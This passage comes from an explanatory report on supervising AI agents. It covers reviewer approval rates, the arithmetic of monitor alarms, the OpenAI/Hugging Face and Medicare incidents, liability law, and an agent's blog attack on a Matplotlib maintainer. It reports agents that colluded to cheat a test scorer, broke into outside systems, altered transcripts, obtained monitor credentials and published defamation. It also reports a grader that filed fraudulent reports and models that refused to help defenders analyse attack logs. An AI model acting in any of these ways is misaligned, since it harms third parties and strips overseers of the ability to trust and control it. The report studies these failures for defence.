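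Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher's quick test was to plot the left and right legs and see whether they alternated, as they do when a fly walks. This test catches large errors, but it would miss a shift of one frame in every label, because the legs would still alternate. An agent can cause such a shift by overlooking that one programming language the lab used counts from zero and another from one.

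Fieldwork like this suggests that a reviewer needs to know the work well enough to recognise a wrong method behind a plausible result, though it can't show how often agents make such errors or how often people miss them. More detailed instructions would prevent some errors, but the laboratory's researchers found that the same problem came up when writing them, because someone had to know which details mattered.

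### What users approve

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Careful reviewers may still approve almost every request. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic tested whether people were paying attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

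The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, of which the testers caught six. A person who reviewed everything the classifier let through would therefore have added almost nothing in this test.

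People may do better in real use, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, because people who click quickly get through more of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, which it used to explain why it had made auto mode the default. It reported in March that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and warned that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But these caveats probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

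Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

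Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably have opinions about plans for their own projects, and many of these rejections may have been matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

This may also explain why experienced users seemed attentive in Anthropic's earlier data, where they interrupted Claude more often than new users did. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down that difference, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. So experienced users may well be watching the direction of the work while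 paying little attention to whether each command is safe.

These results change the earlier sums about when a review is worth its cost. With errors in 1% of bookings and reviews at $2 each, the break-even loss depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch:

| Source of the catch rate | Errors caught | Loss per error at which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed earlier | 70% | $286 |
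| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 54% | $369 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | $1,471 |
| Anthropic, after 50 prompts | about 5% | about $4,000 |

A reflexive click costs far less than $2, though. If it takes five seconds and costs 4 cents, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors is worth paying for once an error costs more than about $29. These approvals would still let through 86% of the errors, and the danger is that the company treats them as real protection and gives the agent more access because a person is "in the loop".

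### Asking less often

Asking people fewer and better questions might reduce approval fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested one way to do this with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

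People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions. Another group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions.

The main reason is that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything individually. Perhaps having set the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison isn't clean, because each person's rules determined which requests that person saw, and Yan added some participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended. Some people may also have been happy to have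 the lounge pass.

In a third group, an AI model screened the actions and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participant. Participants approved 46% of them, so detecting every unrequested action was not enough to stop them all when a person made the final decision.

The "never" rules worked better, blocking all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered without a prompt. For the manager, this suggests turning as many decisions as possible into firm limits and saving her attention for those that depend on the case. Participants in Yan's study may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers partly because they saw a plain description of each action. They also had only 18 decisions to make and no other work to do.

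### Changing how people review

Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies, most of them from research on other kinds of work.

In a batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the changes together. The manager would see the menu, the diets, the price and the cancellation terms side by side, and could notice a conflict that they would miss in four separate approvals. None of the studies above compared batches with single approvals. The closest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants reviewed whole finished tasks and still missed many errors. Batch review also suits only actions that can wait or be reversed.

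A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. If the manager writes down that she expects to pay about $4,600, a recommendation to pay $5,400 should make her ask why. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which measures that make people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance. The experiment is good evidence about advice, but it didn't involve an agent working through a long task. Users may also dislike such measures, which gives companies a reason to leave them out.

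Airports already check whether baggage screeners are paying attention by inserting images of dangerous objects into their X-ray pictures. Anthropic's dangerous command was also a planted error, although it was used to measure attention, not to improve it. A company needs to plant a fair number of errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

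Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A company that plants errors to test its reviewers can reduce this risk by telling them straight after each one that it was a test. It should also make sure a planted error can't take effect if a reviewer approves it.

Research on vigilance in other jobs supports using breaks and rotation to counter fatigue. The decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this, but the study didn't examine whether rest would have restored their attention. To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. The manager could book every tenth lunch herself, which would also keep her up to date on prices. Nobody has yet shown how much practice a supervisor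 of agents needs.

Finally, a company can choose a reviewer who doesn't gain from approving. The manager has a reason to say yes, because she wants the lunch settled and has other work to do. A colleague in finance has no such reason, but he doesn't know about the nut allergy. The studies above didn't test this remedy with agents either, and its value probably depends on how much context the independent reviewer lacks. For this booking, the company could have the manager check the menu against the diets and the colleague approve the payment.

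## Supervising many agents at machine speed

The manager and her colleague in finance can review the arrangements for one lunch. Suppose their company grows into a business that arranges events for other firms, with 1,000 agents that each take 60 actions an hour. At five seconds per action, 83 people would have to read without a break to review everything. In practice, people would see only the actions that software selected.

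Some problems also don't show up in any one agent's log. If 300 agents each pay a deposit to the same new caterer, every payment may look fine by itself.

### Sixty alarms an hour

Suppose the company installs an automated monitor: software, often another AI model, that checks agents' actions and raises alarms about them or stops them. Suppose also that it catches every real incident, that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and that real incidents happen once in a million actions.

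| Agents | False alarms | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every 17 hours | One every two years |
| 1,000 | 60 an hour | One every 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 600 an hour | One every 100 minutes |

About one alarm in a thousand is real in every row. With one agent, a person can still check every alarm. With 1,000 agents, if each check takes five minutes, five people have to be on duty at all times, which requires a staff of about 21 working 40-hour weeks. Each would see a real incident roughly once in ten shifts, and people's attention fades quickly when real incidents are that rare.

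A second monitor that rechecks the alarms could help a lot. If it clears 99% of the false ones and passes on 90% of the real ones, people get about 16 alarms a day, of which one in 12 is real. One person per shift could handle that, but the second monitor would also discard a tenth of the real alarms. These figures hold only if the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

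In July 2026, OpenAI lost track of a large group of agents while testing how well its models could hack. It was running tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The table shows the incident from the supervisors' side, based mainly on OpenAI's technical report.

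| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and decided not to stop the test |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service. They took it offline and began repairs |
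| July 7 | The tests resumed |
| July 9–13 | Agents used outside systems and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
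| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role |

The June 27 alarm came two weeks before the break-in. It was genuine, and staff correctly traced the activity to its source. A more sensitive monitor wouldn't have helped at that point, because the mistake was deciding to let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't explain that decision, but the activity may have looked normal because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

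OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May. Anthropic's groups of agents failed in the same way when the relevant facts were spread among their members.

Some agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. But Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. So an agent can behave well without protecting others from the rest of the group.

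People could hardly have followed the conversation as it happened. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a week. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, which is a week of full-time work for about 15 people.

Investigators found that the agents could already produce answers to the test, and that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their cheating as legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Early reports that the agents were looking for the test's answers were therefore also misleading. The actual motive is worse for supervisors, because it means many agents were working to mislead the software that checked them.

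Investigators examined transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of them. Agents also gained access to credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A company therefore has to keep its logs and monitors where its agents can't access them.

### An unusually dangerous test

This happened during a test, not in a customer deployment. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, also took part. Many of the agents had very large reasoning budgets.

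The test also encouraged persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an ordinary job and permission to give up would have less reason to look for another way to finish the task.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked outside infrastructure during the same kind of test. With the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's product safeguards would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are early results from a company testing its own products, but the safeguards very likely make some difference.

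So the events company can't use the incident to estimate how likely its agents are to attack anyone. The incident is much better evidence about supervision, because staff at an ordinary company can also explain away an alarm or fail to read another team's warning. Hugging Face was a real company too, and it caught and contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but they weren't running during these tests. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For its more capable Astra models, it requires them whenever the models use tools.

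OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's text leaves that decision with people, although Fortune (2026) called the pause automatic. Fortune also reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

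The rule shifts the burden of proof from stopping a test to continuing it. On June 27, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because the alert was correct. The rule only works if someone classifies the alert as serious enough for it to apply.

An hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause is a long time at the agents' speed. In that hour, 700 agents each taking 60 actions an hour would take 42,000 actions. But an hour would have been fast enough in July, because the attack on Hugging Face developed over days. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident. Paging staff early also doesn't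 guarantee that the agents will be stopped in time, as June 27 showed.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI describes the resulting research delays as costly.

### A breach that took weeks to find

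The company later discovered another breach. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in parliament:

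- OpenAI documented the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened.
- It emailed the responsible agency on September 10, another 29 days later.
- The agency's staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of an inbox for tips from the public.
- The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A faster monitor could have removed most of the first delay, but none of the others, including the month between documenting the breach and sending the email.

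OpenAI found the breach only by searching back through billions of training and test runs. This is a good reason to keep detailed logs, since better monitors can later find what earlier ones missed. But searching later was a poor substitute for noticing the breach as it happened, because by August nobody could stop the agent.

Other incidents had similar delays. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October. Most were from May or June and were discovered or disclosed months later. The page lists only the incidents that the company has found.

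### What automated monitors add

An automated monitor can read every action at any hour without getting bored, and look more closely at the few that seem suspicious. In OpenAI's system, detectors that need little computing continuously inspect a model's internal activity as it produces text. They pass possible problems to AI investigators, which use more computing to examine the agent's reasoning and actions in sequence. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. For an events company that spends $100,000 a month on running its agents, that would add about $20,000 a month.

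The sequence of an agent's actions matters because steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. An agent might leak a client's guest list by opening it, saving a copy and then sending an attachment to a supplier, even though each step is routine. For long-running agents, OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user.

A company also needs to monitor its agents as a group. Suppose 700 of its 1,000 agents join an attack over three days, and each sets off one extra alarm. That adds about ten alarms an hour to the usual 60, which could easily be chance. Over a day it adds 233 to the usual 1,440, and chance alone would rarely move the daily total by more than about 75. A daily count could therefore reveal a group problem that no single alarm would. Staff would still have to rule out harmless explanations, such as a software update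 that makes every agent set off slightly more alarms.

A monitor that runs on a model similar to the agents' may accept the same bad reasoning, which would be a correlated failure. In one case Forlini describes, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoned about whether it had permission to spend the money, and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A monitor with similar training might accept that excuse.

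There is little direct evidence for this worry. In another case, an agent got past a government website's access controls, and the AI model grading its work didn't consistently mark this as a problem. But that model's job was to grade research, and it may have missed the behaviour for reasons that had nothing to do with its similarity to the agent. In Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers caught nearly every cheat. A shared model makes shared blind spots more likely, but a company has to test its own monitor to find out how large they are.

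A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being honest. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, that found a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought. A monitor can also misbehave. On October 6, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

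The alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from an ordinary security tool that tracked activity on OpenAI's systems. It detected the main attack late, but it didn't depend on what the agents wrote about themselves. The events company could combine an AI monitor that reads what agents write with plain software that counts payments, messages and new contacts.

### What is left for people

People can't read 60,000 actions an hour, but they can decide what a group of agents may do. Limits on individual agents aren't enough. If a company lets each of 1,000 agents spend $500 a day, the group can spend $500,000 a day, a total the company might never have approved. It should also limit the group's total spending and decide which agents may contact each other.

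People also investigate, and they don't need to read every log to find a common problem. If 5% of agents are doing something they shouldn't, a person who reads 59 agents' logs chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, though they still have to recognise it. For the same chance of seeing a problem that affects one log in a million, they would have to read about three million logs, so people have to leave rare incidents to the monitors.

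Investigators will need AI tools to examine a large incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to search the material. Axios reports that the agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, so it makes sense for people to check the main findings against the original logs.

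They can do that only if the logs exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which information developers and the companies using agents should keep for investigators. According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies after the Hugging Face attack to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

Finally, people need to be able to stop whole groups of agents. Stopping one agent does little if 699 others keep working from its notes. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models by July 23, then found another copy running and stopped it on July 29. It is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent, type of work or task. To know whether a stop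 has worked, the events company would need an up-to-date list of every agent it runs, what each can access and where they share information.

### When to stop first

It seems obviously safer to stop at every alarm and ask questions later, but false stops can be expensive. Let *r* be the share of alarms that are real, *D* the damage that a real incident would do while staff investigate, and *S* the cost of stopping. Stopping first is worthwhile when

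*rD* > *S*.

If one alarm in a thousand is real, stopping an agent at once is worthwhile only when *D* is more than 1,000 times *S*. Suppose stopping one agent for half an hour costs the company $5 in delayed work. A real incident would then have to do more than $5,000 of damage in that half hour. At 60 alarms an hour, about 30 agents would be stopped at any moment, or 3% of the total. The company could probably accept that for agents that handle large payments.

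Stopping all 1,000 agents at every alarm would be impractical. Each stop would cost $5,000, so a real incident would have to put more than $5 million at risk to justify the stops, and with an alarm every minute the agents would never run. Even with the second monitor, the whole group would be idle more than a quarter of the time. Stopping the whole group should require stronger evidence than one alarm, such as similar alarms from many agents or messages between agents that are supposed to work separately.

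OpenAI had the second kind of evidence on June 27. Pausing the test would have delayed some research, but no customer was relying on the result. The case for stopping first is strongest in situations like this, where *S* is small and nobody can say how large *D* could be. It is weaker for agents that are running 40 conferences that morning, because stopping them would leave the guests without lunch.

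False stops can also hinder people dealing with an emergency. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack, it asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the logs. Tom's Hardware reports that both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. This safeguard against attackers held up the defenders, who then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the logs.

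Frequent false stops may also lead staff to clear alerts without checking them, or to switch the monitor off. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for its new system, so outsiders can't judge whether its staff can keep following the 30-minute rule. The rule would be easy to follow at two serious alerts a day, but at 60 an hour, with up to 30 minutes for each, it could occupy 30 people around the clock.

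A partial stop is often less disruptive than a full one. The events company could hold payments and outgoing messages while its agents go on comparing menus. This would stop most of the harm to outsiders and let most of the work continue.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, after repairing the flaws it knew about but before the people in charge understood that agents were working together. Rebuilding the shared service had wiped the agents' message board as a side effect, but they had a new one by July 8.

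## Who must supervise, and who answers for harm

The events company can stop its own 1,000 agents because it runs the systems they work on, but it has no authority over a caterer's agent that sends them false prices. It can't read that agent's logs, switch it off, or take back a payment once the caterer has received it. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't give the company that authority.

The caterer does have that authority, but it may have no reason to use it if it profits from the false prices. So when agents belong to different parties, somebody has to decide who may inspect an agent, who may stop it, and who pays for the harm if nobody stops it.

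### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or which a platform sets. In the third, agents meet in an open environment with no common authority, although some may follow voluntary standards.

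| | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what agents do | The organisation sees everything | Each firm sees its own agents, and the platform may see what passes between them | Each firm sees only its own agents |
| Who can stop an agent | The organisation | The agent's owner, or the platform by suspending it | The agent's owner |
| Who can correct the result | The organisation, inside its own systems | The firms, through cancellation periods or a dispute process | The firms, if the other side cooperates or a court intervenes |
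| A failure no single party can fix | Agents' reasoning becomes unreadable | Firms' records don't join up | A failure spreads through shared tools |

Even an organisation that governs every agent depends on the developers of its models. If it monitors its agents by reading their reasoning, that reasoning must stay readable. Models reason in human language because developers trained them on human text, but further training for performance can make the reasoning harder to follow. Reid and colleagues note that the documentation for Claude Fable 5 discusses this tendency. The events company can't retrain the model, and a developer that accepts somewhat lower performance to keep reasoning readable may lose customers to one that doesn't.

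Under shared rules, a firm can keep perfect records and still be unable to show what went wrong. Suppose the wrong menu arrives, the manager's log and the caterer's log show different orders, and neither firm can check the other's log. The firms need a common way to identify agents, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and signed records of what each firm's agents did. A signature stops a firm from secretly changing its record later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

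Shared rules can work very well. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Such flights are routine because both countries follow the same international framework.

The open environment has no equivalent. Suppose agents at dozens of companies use a free menu-translation tool from a public directory, and an attacker changes the tool so that its output includes an instruction to forward customers' data. The events company can stop using the tool, and the directory can remove it, but other directories may hold copies, and some agents may already have passed the instruction on. Nobody can halt every platform that agents use in the way a stock exchange can halt trading on the market it runs. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the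 disruption if it tried.

A company can also move into a lower tier without deciding to. Researchers at Zenity Labs planted an instruction that made an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages through it from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A firm whose agent did this would still think it was dealing with known partners under agreed rules.

### What the rules require now

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the firms that put AI systems on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

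Neither duty applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

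Even when Article 14 applies, it will not cover many of the agents that trade with one another. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but an agent is high-risk only if it is a regulated product, a safety component of one, or intended for one of eight areas such as education or justice. An agent that books caterers meets none of these conditions, but one that screens job applications from waiters probably is high-risk, because recruitment is on the list.

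For the agents it covers, Article 14 deals with a single system and the people who oversee it. The events company will need to be able to stop its own recruiting agent, but Article 14 gives the company no power over an applicant's agent that feeds the recruiting agent false answers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors that arise from interaction with other systems. This should make each system more robust, but it doesn't require anyone to watch the interaction.

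Gardhouse and colleagues trace the poor fit to three assumptions behind the Act: that an AI system has clear boundaries when a firm deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each firm involved has a distinct role. All three are harder to maintain when an agent finds new tools and partners as it works. The researchers also argue that agents complicate the Act's division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay intervention.

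Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI comes closer to addressing the problem. The government launched it in January 2026 and updated it on May 20. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update added case studies that cover multi-agent systems, agents supplied by third parties, and people's tendency to over-trust automation. Reid and colleagues cite the January version in support of two measures that matter when firms' agents interact. One is labelling data with its origin as it passes from agent to agent. The other is mapping which data passes from one organisation to another, so that each can check the flows against its own obligations. Because the framework is guidance, it gives a firm no right to inspect or stop other firms' agents, though it can help the firm prepare for them.

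The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in 2026. Reid and colleagues list it, along with the Singapore framework, as guidance on single agents, and say organisations should treat such guidance as a starting point before they consider failures between agents.

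Guidance can still affect who pays for harm. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may well ask whether it followed official advice. But none of the three documents currently gives anyone a legal duty to supervise interactions between two firms' agents.

### Who pays for a bad contract

Reid and colleagues describe a bad deal that involves no lie or attack. A company lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, someone at the company realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Suppose the price is $18,000.

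The buyer will probably have to pay. An agent has no legal personality and no money, so the law holds the firm that deployed it responsible. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The seller had no way of knowing about the new limit. A company that withdraws an employee's authority without telling the people he deals with often has to honour the contracts he makes, and a court could easily treat an AI agent the same way.

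The seller's position is weaker if its agent knew about the mistake or caused it, but it isn't obvious what it means for an agent to know something. Singapore's highest court considered a similar question in 2020. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had triggered automatic orders for some customers, and a trading program belonging to a firm called B2C2 filled them at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, found that he hadn't known of any such mistake, and ruled against Quoine.

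That test suits a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, but it suits a language model much less well because the seller's engineers can't predict every tactic their agent will try. If the agent invents a rival bid to push up the price, there may be nobody at the seller's company who knew about it or wanted it. A court that looked only for a person's knowledge might then let the seller keep the money.

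It would be better to hold the seller to its agent's statements, as if an employee had made them. A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024, after an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

The buyer could try to recover its loss from the model's developer, but would probably fail because the agent never received the new limit. It would have a better claim if the model had received the limit and exceeded it, though developers' contracts usually restrict what customers can recover. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. But they allow individuals to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, and don't cover a company's loss on a bad deal.

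The buyer may also struggle to prove its case. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model developers, the firms that build systems on their models, and the firms that use those systems. Here, the developer may know how often its model forgets an instruction, while only the buyer knows how its access system works.

A marketplace is mainly responsible for doing what its terms promise. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could have both agents confirm the terms of a deal in a standard form before they commit, and give their principals time to cancel. If the marketplace's own terms include a cancellation period and it ignores it, the buyer has a good claim. Without such a term, the buyer probably doesn't. A marketplace that cancels deals without a right to do so may also be liable. Quoine was the marketplace in its case, and the court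 held that it had broken its contract by reversing trades that its terms made final. An operator that halts agents in an emergency could face the same argument.

One sensible principle is to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a mistake like this happens in one deal in 1,000 and costs the buyer $8,000, or $8 per deal on average. Having the buyer's agent recheck its limit before signing would cost a fraction of a cent. Having the marketplace hold every deal for a day might cost $20 per deal, which is too much if it prevents only this mistake. The developer can't do much about a limit that never reaches its model. So the buyer should bear the loss, which gives it a reason to fix its access system.

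The principle is harder to apply when nobody can tell whose action caused the harm. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the records are incomplete, cases where they are complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, and cases where there was no decisive step. As an example of the third, if 300 firms' agents each place a reasonable order with the same small caterer within a minute, the caterer may be unable to deliver any of them. Better logs wouldn't identify a culprit, because no single order caused the failure. The marketplace would need a rule, agreed in advance, on who bears such losses.

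### An agent whose owner nobody could find

A claim for damages also needs a defendant. In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun submitted code for a minor performance improvement, Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to the post. According to a news summary in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh had cited a requirement that contributions come from people.

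Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. The account's public records showed that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was running the account, but it didn't show who was running the software. The agent used OpenClaw, which anyone can install on their own computer. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people host themselves.

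Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward and prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. The key would have shown that someone controlled the account, but not who they were. Someone eventually came forward in a statement on the agent's blog, but stayed anonymous.

The operator, whose account appears in a later post on The Shamblog, described the agent as a social experiment. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they usually gave instructions of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

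Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. These are only his estimates, and he was the target of the attack. Outsiders can see the agent's public actions but have to rely on the operator's account of what happened in private.

Whether the operator ordered the attack would matter in court. If they did, they used a tool to defame someone, which is a familiar kind of case. If they didn't, their liability may depend on whether they were careless. The version of the agent's personality file that the operator published describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down". A reasonable person might have foreseen trouble from giving such an agent a public blog and telling it not to ask for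 help. But the file may be incomplete or invented, and the agent could edit it, so it isn't clear who wrote which lines.

In either case, Shambaugh would need the operator's name to sue. He argues for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. Large organisations can also have trouble identifying an agent's operator. Hugging Face, for example, detected the attack on its systems in July 2026 before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

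Signed mandates and verified identities would help only with agents that carry them, and an operator who wants to hide can leave them off. A site could refuse agents without them, but those agents might pose as people. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with securing websites, which became much easier once Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. No widely trusted issuer does this for agents.

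Compulsory identification would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a dissident who uses an agent to publish. As a compromise, the issuer could keep the owner's name private unless a court ordered its release. Platforms can also act without knowing the owner's name. GitHub, for example, can suspend an agent's account, although the agent could then open another.

### Blaming the person in the loop

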